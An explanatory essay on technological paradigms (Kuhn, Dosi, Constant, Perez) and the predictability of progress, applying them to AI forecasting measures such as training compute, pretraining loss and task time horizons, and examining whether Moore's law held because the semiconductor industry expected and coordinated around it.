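# Technological paradigms and the predictability of progress in AI hardware and algorithms

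## What is a paradigm, and what is measured when AI progress is forecast?

Some technologies improve at a nearly constant percentage rate for decades. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation (later an industry target) that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Artificial intelligence (AI) also has trends in the amount of computation used to train models, how well models predict text, and the length of the tasks they can complete. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate what AI will be able to do. Historians and economists of technology use the idea of a paradigm, borrowed from the history of science, to explain why such trends hold for long periods and then sometimes change.

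### Kuhn's account of science

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described paradigms as achievements that a whole field recognizes and that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". He used the word loosely, and one sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman, counted at least twenty-two meanings in the book. Kuhn reduced them to two in a 1969 postscript.

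The broader meaning of "paradigm" covers everything that members of a scientific community share: the equations they use without dispute, their favorite models and analogies, and their standards, such as a preference for accurate numerical predictions. The narrower meaning, which Kuhn thought was deeper, is the exemplar, a solved problem that serves as a pattern for solving others. Physics students all start with the same few exemplars, such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. They often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the exercises at the end. They overcome this difficulty once they see a new problem as similar to one they have solved, and Kuhn argued that researchers work in much the same way.

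Kuhn argued in *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, that once a group accepts a paradigm, its members no longer need to justify their field from first principles in every new work. They can go straight to narrow and exacting problems. He called this activity normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a solution, and rules limit what counts as one. Researchers working within a paradigm similarly have good reason to think that a problem has an answer, and they often know roughly what it will be but not how to reach it. Kuhn thought normal science seems to move quickly partly because its practitioners pick problems that they can expect to solve if they are clever enough.

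Researchers who know what to expect can also notice when it fails to happen. In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn used the term anomaly for a violation of the expectations that a paradigm creates. His clearest case of anomalies piling up is Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the center and built each planet's path out of combined circles. Its predictions were good but never quite matched the best observations, and generations of astronomers treated the small discrepancies as puzzles. They could always remove a given discrepancy by adjusting the circles, but the correction tended to bring out an error somewhere else, and over the centuries the system grew complicated much faster than it grew accurate. By the early sixteenth century, a growing number of Europe's best astronomers thought the approach was failing at its own traditional problems,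 and pressure to reform the calendar made the failure more urgent. Kuhn called this condition a crisis. Copernicus responded with a sun-centered system, and Kuhn called such a change from one paradigm to another that is incompatible with it a scientific revolution.

A scientific revolution can occur without a sudden improvement in predictions. Kuhn noted that Ptolemy's predictions of the planets' positions were as good as those of Copernicus. A chart of prediction error would have shown nothing remarkable in 1543, when Copernicus published, even though astronomy had acquired a new set of problems and a new route to later gains.

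Not every anomaly leads to a crisis. Kuhn pointed out in *The Response to Crisis* that all theories leave some results unexplained, and that scientists mostly set these aside. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was fine and that earlier mathematicians had applied it wrongly. Even a full crisis may end without a new paradigm, either because the old methods solve the problem or because scientists leave it for a later generation. Scientists do not give up the old paradigm until they have a replacement. People in the middle of a crisis therefore cannot reliably tell how it will end.

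In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn loosened his scheme by allowing that a revolution can happen without a crisis, though a crisis usually comes first. He added that a crisis can start outside the field that suffers it, for instance when another specialty develops a new instrument. He also insisted that a revolution may reorganize the work of fewer than twenty-five people and look like ordinary progress to everyone else. Whether a new AI method counts as a paradigm change therefore depends partly on whose work one is looking at.

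Kuhn was writing about science, and he conceded in his preface that the book has almost nothing on the role of technological advance. In the postscript he was puzzled that readers applied his theses to other fields, since he had taken the picture of stable periods and sharp breaks from historians of art, literature and politics. The idea is hard to apply to engineering for two reasons. First, Kuhn grouped technology with medicine and law as fields that exist mainly to serve an outside social need, and there is no assurance that such a need can be met. His example was a cure for cancer, which is an important problem but often not a puzzle in his sense. Second, normal science lets researchers anticipate what they will find, but Kuhn gave no rate at which they find it, which is needed to forecast when progress will occur.

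The historian Edward Constant and the economist Giovanni Dosi later adapted the idea to technology. In this sense, a paradigm is the set of model solutions, problems and standards that a research or engineering community works with. Normal progress is the improvement the community makes by solving those problems without questioning the paradigm.

### From money to ability

Forecasters of AI track several quantities, and these form a rough chain that begins with money. The price-performance of chips is the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys. Multiplying it by what a developer spends on a training run gives training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model:

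$$\text{training compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{operations per dollar}$$

More compute lets a developer train a larger model or use more data. Developers also learn to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a third of the training compute, algorithmic progress over the year was threefold.

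Next comes pretraining loss. Language models go through a first and very large stage of training, pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Loss measures how badly they do this on text that they have not seen. For a text of $N$ pieces,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is $e^L$, would be 4: it would be as unsure as someone guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both numbers, and log-perplexity is simply another name for the loss.

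OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques, though they look diverse, only harness the intelligence that comes out of this prediction training. He therefore proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's record of it. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Two losses are comparable only if developers measured them on the same material, because some text is easier to predict.

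Users of AI care about loss only to the extent that it correlates with ability. The usual measure of ability is a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100%, and a model that gets everything right may be just good enough for the test or far beyond it. Capability indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combine many benchmarks into one score, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models score near 100% on easier ones.

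Another way around the ceiling is to measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, it succeeded on around half of the software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. The model may have needed far less time than the engineer, and most employers would want a success rate well above half.

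Dollars convert into compute by multiplication, and compute has a close statistical relation to loss, described by formulas called scaling laws. Loss is less closely related to ability, because developers keep training their models after pretraining and can also let them reason for longer before answering. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast ECI scores rose among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and which had the same pretraining perplexity. They rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the improvement came without any fall in loss. Ivanov was unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, but even the lower end of the range implies that loss alone is not a reliable measure of ability.

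### Why exponential growth looks like a straight line

Most of these quantities grow, or have grown, roughly exponentially, meaning that they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If a quantity starts at $q_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$q(t) = q_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the floor for a long time and then shoots up, which makes it hard to judge by eye. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

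$$\log q(t) = \log q_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\, t$$

and this is the equation of a straight line with slope $(\log 2)/T$. A logarithmic scale does the same thing graphically, by giving equal space to equal ratios: the distance from 1 to 10 is the distance from 10 to 100. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the growth rate itself has changed. (Log-perplexity is already a logarithm, so a straight line on an ordinary chart of it corresponds to a constant percentage fall in perplexity.)

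A doubling time of $T$ months means growth by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ a year. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled around every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about 10-fold growth a year. At the slower rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours after one year and 54 after two. At the faster rate, it would reach about 50 hours after one year and 500 after two, or roughly three months of full-time human work.

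Logarithms also help identify which measurement errors matter to a forecast. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every value by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Time horizons can contain large errors. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. When Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did,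 the error would grow with task length, and the slope would be wrong too.

Even an accurately measured slope can be misleading, since several of these trends are products of other trends. Suppose that spending on training doubles each year while chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. Training compute then grows 2.8-fold a year. On a logarithmic chart, the two slopes add up to a single straight line, which would stay straight even if chip improvement slowed, as long as developers could raise spending enough to compensate.

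A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows that a growth rate has been constant so far, but not why it should stay constant. Any reason to expect that has to come from which problems people in the field choose, which methods they share and how their work is funded. Kuhn expected these to stay stable for long periods and occasionally change. Under what conditions, then, does the line predict future progress?

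## Why would progress within a technological paradigm be steady?

Engineers who share a paradigm mostly agree on what to improve next. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, defined a technological paradigm as a "model" and a "pattern" for solving selected technological problems, using selected principles of natural science and selected materials. He called the normal problem solving within it a technological trajectory. In the semiconductor paradigm, for example, the main problem is to fit more and smaller circuits on a chip, the science is solid-state physics and the material is mostly silicon.

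When engineers select some problems, they also stop looking at others. Dosi thought this could leave whole firms nearly blind to the alternatives, and Constant found the same in the history of engines. No maker of piston aircraft engines independently developed a turbojet, no designer of ordinary steam engines invented the steam turbine, and no builder of steam locomotives independently developed the diesel. Constant explained this by arguing that each device has a community of practitioners who share an idea of what the device is and how to improve it. He called the work of refining and extending the device "normal technology". *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019), a history of IBM's superconducting computers, summarizes Constant's idea of a paradigm as a coherent basis for action, not just a device or process.

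The American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had reached a similar view in 1977. They used the term "technological regime" for engineers' beliefs about what was feasible or at least worth attempting. Their example was the DC-3, a 1930s airliner with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. For about two decades designers mostly built larger and more efficient planes on that pattern, because they had a good idea of how much further the design could be improved. Nelson and Winter also noticed that some kinds of improvement, such as replacing human work with machines, occur in many industries at once, and they called these natural trajectories. Mechanization has continued in many sectors and countries largely regardless of changes in relative prices, according to *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009).

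Practitioners also agree on what counts as better. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, pointed out that everyone expected microprocessors to become smaller, faster and cheaper, but expected cars and airplanes in the 1950s and 1960s to get bigger. A new paradigm can change these standards. Engineers who built electronics from vacuum tubes worried about heat loss and the quality of the vacuum. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization mattered far more.

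Dosi and Nelson argue that the evidence shows most advances falling in a narrow range of the possible designs. If technologies were perfectly malleable, manufacturers with different customers and different energy prices would try ever more varied combinations of features. Limited knowledge is part of the reason they don't. For example, nobody currently knows how to make extremely pure silicon without using a great deal of energy, however expensive energy is. Practitioners can share methods without sharing a design. Drug researchers have common methods of search, but two drugs for the same disease may have quite different molecules.

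### How a paradigm gets chosen

Science usually makes more technologies possible than anyone develops. Dosi argued that economic and institutional forces, including firms' hopes of profit and the needs of public agencies, determine which ones are developed. The requirements of the American space and military programs, for instance, influenced the early direction of semiconductor devices. The outcome is not fixed in advance. According to the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his paper, Dosi could offer no mathematical model to predict which paradigm would emerge.

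Once a paradigm is in place, customers still matter, mainly because they affect how much work goes into it. The economist Jacob Schmookler found that patenting tends to follow sales with a short lag. As cars and tractors replaced horses in the first half of the twentieth century, patents on motor vehicles rose and patents on horseshoes fell. But Christopher Freeman, in a later review cited by Dosi and Nelson, concluded that most "demand led" innovations were fairly minor ones along established trajectories. Schmookler's pattern did not hold in the early years of synthetic materials, drugs and robotics. Demand therefore seems more likely to sustain a trajectory than to start one.

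### How small improvements add up to a smooth trend

Progress within a paradigm can be steady partly because each solution tends to create the next problem. Nineteenth-century users of machine tools always wanted faster cutting. Higher speeds put more stress on the blades, so inventors developed new blade materials. The blades also ran hotter, so inventors worked on cooling. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called such bottlenecks "focusing devices". Engineers seldom run out of them, and the next problem is usually close to one they have just solved.

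Another source is averaging. Suppose that engineers make $n$ small improvements in a year and that each raises performance by some percentage. On a logarithmic scale the improvements add up:

$$\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are performance at the start and end of the year and $g_i$ is the contribution of improvement $i$. If the contributions are independent, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then the year's total has mean $n\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Its typical fluctuation, relative to its size, is

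$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{n\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, the growth rate of a field with one improvement a year will vary by about 100% of its average. With a hundred improvements a year, it will vary by about 10%. Dosi and Nelson report a similar pattern: progress is more irregular in individual firms and plants than in the industry as a whole. The calculation fails if a few breakthroughs account for most of the gain. It also assumes that engineers keep finding about as many improvements, of about the same percentage size, every year, which is much of what a theory of steady progress should explain.

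Learning through production offers a partial explanation. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production. Dosi and Nelson write it as

$$p = \alpha X^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is unit cost, $X$ is everything produced so far, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for the technology, with $\beta$ negative when costs are falling. If total production grows exponentially, as $X = X_0 e^{gt}$, then

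$$p = \alpha X_0^{\beta}\, e^{\beta g t}$$

and the cost falls exponentially with time. With $\beta = -0.32$, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20%. If production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, but if sales slow and the doubling takes four years, so does the fall in cost. A steady trend over time may thus owe its steadiness to a growing market. Not all learning needs new equipment or a growing market, though. A Swedish steel mill at Horndal raised its productivity by around 2% a year while its equipment stayed the same.

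Perez expected the pace to change over a technology's life. In her account improvement is slow at first, while producers and users are still learning what the product should be. It speeds up once a dominant design emerges and slows again as the possibilities run out. She drew this as a logistic curve, which has the formula

$$q(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the initial growth rate and $t_0$ is the time at which the technology is halfway there. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - q/K)$. A technology at 5% of its ceiling still grows at 95% of the initial rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at half that rate. On a logarithmic chart the early part would look almost straight, so a forecaster who saw only that part could not locate the ceiling. Perez's curve describes how much of a technology's potential people have put to use, which nobody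 can measure until they know what the potential was. It is a reason to expect a slowdown eventually but not a way to date it.

She applied the same idea to whole economies. A techno-economic paradigm is a common-sense model of best practice that spreads from a group of new industries to the rest. She counted five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including the age of oil, the automobile and mass production (from Ford's first Model T in 1908) and the information age (from Intel's microprocessor in 1971). The industries in a revolution use similar skills and suppliers, and they buy from each other. Growth and innovation in computers therefore lead to more in semiconductors, and vice versa, which helps keep progress in both steady.

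None of these mechanisms explains why some fields improve so much faster than others. Dosi and Nelson attribute most of the difference to richer technological opportunities, and the fastest-moving fields tend to have strong applied sciences or engineering disciplines behind them. Dosi and Nelson doubt that patents matter much. In a 1985 survey by Richard Levin and colleagues, more than 90% of industries reported at least one effective way of protecting new products from imitation, yet their rates of progress varied widely. These findings allow a rough guess about which fields will improve quickly, but not an estimate of their doubling times.

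### How a forecast can become a target

Engineers' beliefs determine what they work on, and their beliefs about the rate of progress may also help to determine the rate. In *Forceful Futures*, Van Lente (2000) described how a promise turns into a requirement, an idea he had developed with Arie Rip, another scholar of science and technology. Someone claims that a technology will soon do something useful. If enough people find the claim credible, firms and funding agencies put the technology on their agendas and set aside money for it. Researchers then have to show progress toward what was promised to keep their support, and firms worry that their competitors will get there first. By this stage, even people who doubted the promise at the start find it hard to ignore.

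MacKenzie (1996) argued in *Knowing Machines* that technological trajectories are partly self-fulfilling prophecies. The standard example, from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that a technology will progress steadily can produce steady progress.

Suppose everyone in the computer business believes that chips double in performance every two years. A software company starts work on a program that will take two years to finish and designs it for machines twice as fast as today's. A computer maker plans such a machine and looks for a supplier. The chipmakers know what the customer will want, so they set their research budgets and order new manufacturing equipment to reach that level in time. The equipment makers do the same one step further back. (The chip industry later wrote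 such expectations down in a shared roadmap.)

A chipmaker that falls behind the expected rate of improvement will lose orders, so it spends more to catch up. A chipmaker that could reach the target a year early has less reason to do so, because the extra research is expensive and the software and other parts of the machine will not be ready. Progress therefore stays close to the expected rate, and each doubling of performance that arrives on schedule after two years gives everyone more reason to expect the next.

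This would explain both why progress continues and why it is steady, since the shared belief discourages companies from running ahead or falling behind. It also implies that the rate is partly a convention. If the same companies had settled on doubling every three years, they might have kept to that just as regularly.

Belief cannot help companies meet a physically impossible target, and if each doubling costs more than the last, they need customers or investors who will pay more each time. It also matters who holds the belief. In the 1970s prominent physicists warned that semiconductors were close to a plateau, and IBM, then the world's largest computer company, worked on a superconducting alternative from 1964 to 1983. But the firms that made semiconductors kept investing, and the plateau did not arrive.

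People outside the industry can make a prediction come true by doing nothing. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warned that people who should help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology may give up if they think the trends are inescapable. The trends then look inevitable because nobody slows or redirects them.

MacKenzie concluded that Nelson, Winter and Dosi were wrong to think of trajectories as "natural". He wanted researchers to study how people in companies actually do their financial reckoning about technology, rather than how economic theory implies they should, and he called this "ethnoaccountancy". Dosi and Nelson later conceded part of the point. They wrote that, strictly speaking, nothing about the long trend toward mechanization is "natural", but they still thought the trend reflected something very general.

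Researchers still disagree about how much of the regularity comes from knowledge and how much from expectations. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, argued that each body of knowledge shapes both the rate and the direction of change, to a first approximation regardless of market incentives. If so, a trend should survive large changes in prices and break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes. On MacKenzie's view, it could also break because people stopped believing in it, even if the knowledge stayed the same. Good natural experiments for separating the two explanations are rare because engineers usually lose faith in a trend when they run into technical trouble.

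Dosi and Nelson report that analysts have found trajectories almost whenever they plotted the data, for example in aircraft from the DC-3 to the Airbus A380 and in steelmaking from the crucible to the basic oxygen furnace. A shared forecast is unlikely to have coordinated all of steelmaking over that period, so expectations are probably not the whole explanation. But historians mostly plot technologies that succeeded, so their data cannot show how often a promising technology fails to settle into a trajectory.

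### Where engineering differs from Kuhn's science

In Kuhn's account, a scientific community normally gives up one paradigm when it accepts another, but engineers can work with both. De Liso and colleagues found that the superconducting paradigm developed alongside semiconductors for nearly twenty years. Competition may even help the older technology by prompting its makers to improve it, which historians call the sailing-ship effect. De Liso and colleagues raise the possibility that IBM's well-publicized superconducting project had this effect on semiconductors. If so, competition from superconductors made the semiconductor trend look more secure.

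Engineers can also compare performance across paradigms more easily than Kuhn's scientists could. Kuhn thought that supporters of rival theories disagree partly about which problems a theory must solve, so no neutral test can settle the matter. But anyone can compare the cost of a million calculations on a vacuum-tube machine with the cost on a transistor machine. Dosi and Nelson include charts of this kind, drawing on work by the economist William Nordhaus, in which computing improves over the long run through several families of devices, although the slope changes with the paradigm. This helps forecasters because a trend in cost per calculation can outlast the technology that started it. However, the chart may leave out qualities, such as size, that become important only under the new paradigm.

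Another difference is that scientists mainly have to convince other scientists, whereas engineers need someone to buy the result. Airlines, for example, give aircraft manufacturers a long list of precise requirements and have the expertise to check them, and regulators add safety standards. Project Sappho, a study that compared successful innovations with similar ones that failed, found that the successful innovators had usually understood their users better. A trajectory can therefore stop while there are still problems its engineers could solve. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, but supersonic travel never became widespread, and today's airliners fly below the speed of sound. Anyone extending the trend in airliner speed through Concorde would have overestimated how much supersonic travel airlines could sell, even though engineers could build the aircraft.

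Engineers also have less theory to rely on than Kuhn's normal scientists. People built working steam engines before they had a theory of how the engines convert heat into work, and airplanes flew decades before applied science could show that flight was possible. Even good science can seldom predict exactly how a device will perform in use, so firms build prototypes and test them. Kuhn's scientists can usually assume that their puzzle has a solution, but engineers often have to find out by trying, which makes it harder to predict how long a problem will take.

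According to the STEPS Centre, Dosi accepted that the likeness between science and technology might be tenuous. But the argument for steady progress relies on only part of Kuhn's account. It requires that engineers share problems, methods and standards for a long time, and there is good evidence that they do. Engineering mostly lacks a single judge and a clean replacement of one paradigm by another, so forecasters have less reason to expect a change of paradigm to show up as a clear break in the data.

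### Recognizing a paradigm before it ends

Using paradigms to explain steady progress can be circular. If historians identify a paradigm by a period of steady progress, they cannot then use the paradigm to explain why the progress was steady. Forecasters also have to identify the paradigm before the period is over.

Dosi replied that he doubted anyone could tell in advance which of two technological paths was superior. Objective comparisons might be possible, but only after the event and once people had chosen what to measure. Dosi and Nelson offer a way to avoid the circularity by describing a paradigm through its contents: a body of practice, often a notion of the desired design, and a body of understanding that professionals in the field largely share. An observer can look for these in textbooks, training and research plans without using performance data. Patents might serve too, since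 an applicant has to explain how an invention goes beyond earlier ones. If applicants began to describe different problems, that would be evidence of a new paradigm whether or not performance had changed.

Dosi and Nelson also call every advance along an existing trajectory normal progress, however large or fast, and reserve "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm. By this definition, a sudden acceleration is not evidence of a new paradigm, and a new paradigm can begin without any acceleration.

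Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, applied Dosi's framework to AI while the trajectory was still under way. He contrasted an older paradigm, in which researchers wrote knowledge as explicit rules, with the current one, in which models learn statistical patterns from large datasets. The current paradigm's dominant method of search is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power. One could already check that description against what AI developers do and spend. It gives a good idea of what they will try next, but not of how much better the results will be or how many more rounds of scaling will be worthwhile.

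In general, the theory implies little more than that, while a paradigm lasts, improvement should continue in the same few characteristics, by similar methods, and without wild swings from year to year. The rate of improvement has to be estimated from data, and the theory doesn't predict when that rate will change. Dosi and Nelson thought that extending a trajectory forward reduces uncertainty about what a technology will be able to do, but that the result is "a far cry from any unbiased expectation" of the time and cost of getting there. They cited studies that had found systematic errors in forecasts of research costs, future demand and the profits from new products.

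## Did Moore's law hold because the industry expected it to?

The number of transistors on a chip is the best available test of whether shared expectations keep progress steady, because half a century of forecasts, industry plans and results is on record.

### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that the cost per component is lowest at a certain circuit size. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and at some size the manufacturer throws away so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest size at about 50 components in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year.

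A simple model shows what has to improve for this to happen. Suppose that a chip with $n$ components costs $C$ to make, mostly because of its package, and that each component has a small chance $d$ of ruining it. About $e^{-dn}$ of the chips will work, so the cost per working component is

$$c(n) = \frac{C\,e^{dn}}{n}$$

which is lowest at $n = 1/d$. If the best size is 50, each component has a 2% chance of ruining the chip. Halving that chance doubles the best size and halves the cost of each component. Moore was therefore extrapolating the size that made economic sense, which depended on how well factories worked.

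According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. He extended it for ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975, and argued that this many would fit into a quarter of a square inch with the tolerances that manufacturers already used. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip work and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed", which is close to Kuhn's idea of a puzzle.

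Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year, and he split the growth into its sources. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold, which is 16 doublings in 16 years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. In doublings,

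$$16 \approx \underbrace{4.3}_{\text{larger chips}} + \underbrace{5.0}_{\text{finer lines}} + \underbrace{6.6}_{\text{cleverness}}$$

Moore saw no reason for improvements in chip area or line width to slow down. But the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Chip area and line width had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. He therefore predicted that the rate would fall to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and it stayed near that for about four decades.

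In 1975, Moore predicted that yearly doubling would end because one source of improvement was about to run out, an argument that did not depend on what anyone believed. The slowdown counts against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling account, since publishing a forecast of yearly doubling did not keep yearly doubling going. However, the industry had not yet organized itself around the forecast in 1975.

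### How the industry turned a forecast into a plan

That began in 1987, when American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese ones. The US Defense Department agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a $200-million-a-year research consortium of American chip companies. Its planners held workshops on around 30 topics, such as lithography (printing circuit patterns with light) and etching. In 1991 a government-sponsored workshop considered whether the industry could make a one-billion-bit memory chip by 2000, about one generation early. Participants generally thought it could, but many in the industry doubted that the acceleration would pay.

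The first comprehensive 15-year roadmap followed in 1992. Moore chaired the meeting, which brought about 200 people from companies, universities and government to Irving, Texas, for three days. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how it worked. (William Spencer ran SEMATECH, and Thomas Seidel chaired the roadmap's group on wiring.) Organizers circulated a draft, 11 technical groups revised it, and the groups then met separately and together until they agreed. They set targets for each generation of chips, including these:

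| Start of production | Smallest feature (millionths of a meter) | Bits per memory chip | Memory chip area (mm²) | Wafer processing cost per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.50 | 16 million | 132 | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 200 | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 320 | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 500 | $3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 billion | 700 | $3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 1,000 | $3.50 |

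Each row implies a division of labor. Between 1992 and 1995, memory per chip was to rise fourfold. Shrinking features from 0.50 to 0.35 microns would double the number of bits in a given area, and a larger chip would add a factor of 1.5. Designers had to find the remaining factor of 1.3 through better layouts. The processing cost per bit would fall by about 28% a year, in line with the 25% to 30% annual gains the industry was used to. The groups also allotted 35% of the budget for each square centimeter to lithography and 25% to multilevel wiring and etching.

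Suppliers had to coordinate because none of their products was much use alone. A lithography machine that prints finer lines needs light-sensitive coatings that can record them, more precise masks to carry the pattern, and instruments to check the result. Chip designers need software that can handle the extra transistors. Lithography machines also take years to develop, so their makers have to commit money long before any chipmaker can place an order.

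By 1994 people were using the name "Moore's law" for a fourfold increase every three years, or one doubling every 18 months. Nearly 300 people took part in that year's update. Many experts doubted that the pace could continue for another 15 years, but they could not agree on when or how it would slow. The organizers therefore assumed that it would continue, which made the target partly a default.

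Moore's law served some companies better than others. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, used company papers and interviews to argue that Moore had designed the law as a tool for selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law and helped establish the industry's roadmaps. In Lécuyer's account, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

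Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its tables marked in red any target for which "manufacturable solutions are not known". In an edition from the early 2000s, most of the red targets fell within the next five years. Companies were therefore committing to near-term targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. This goes beyond Kuhn's picture, in which researchers choose puzzles they expect to solve.

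### Room to shrink and the effort it took

Chips had an unusual amount of room to improve. In 1975 Moore judged that devices were still far from limits set by the charge on the electron or the size of atoms. Twenty years later, Spencer and Seidel saw no major physical barrier for another 15 to 20 years. Shrinking transistors also made them both faster and cheaper, at least until the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation.

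Physical room explains why progress was possible, but not why it should have come to one doubling every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at what the companies put in. They defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of transistor density}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

They assumed a constant 35% a year for the numerator, which corresponds to doubling every two years. They calculated the denominator by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although companies spent some of it on equipment.

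By this measure, research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Since the growth rate had stayed about the same, each doubling took about 18 times as much research, and research productivity had halved roughly every ten years. The factor depends on which spending is included. Bloom and colleagues got a factor of 8 when they weighted each company's budget by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and 26 with a broader count. Counting Intel alone gave 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. If the data miss some early companies, the true increase is smaller.

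These figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened without the extra effort. Suppose that density $A$ grows at the rate $g = aSA^{-\beta}$, where $S$ is research effort, $a$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as chips get denser. For $g$ to stay at 35% a year while $S$ grew at 6.8%, $\beta$ must be about 0.19. If companies had frozen their effort at the 1971 level, density after $t$ years would have been

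$$\frac{A(t)}{A(0)} = (1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. By 2014 it would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of about 3 million-fold, and the doubling time would have stretched from two years to nearly eight. The calculation assumes that difficulty depends only on density, so it is no more than an illustration, but it shows how much of the straight line could be due to growing budgets.

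Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that the finding should not surprise anyone. The latest doubling adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first one did, and there is no obvious reason it should take the same number of researchers. This is a fair criticism of growth models that treat constant research productivity as normal, but Moore's law still depended on rising research effort.

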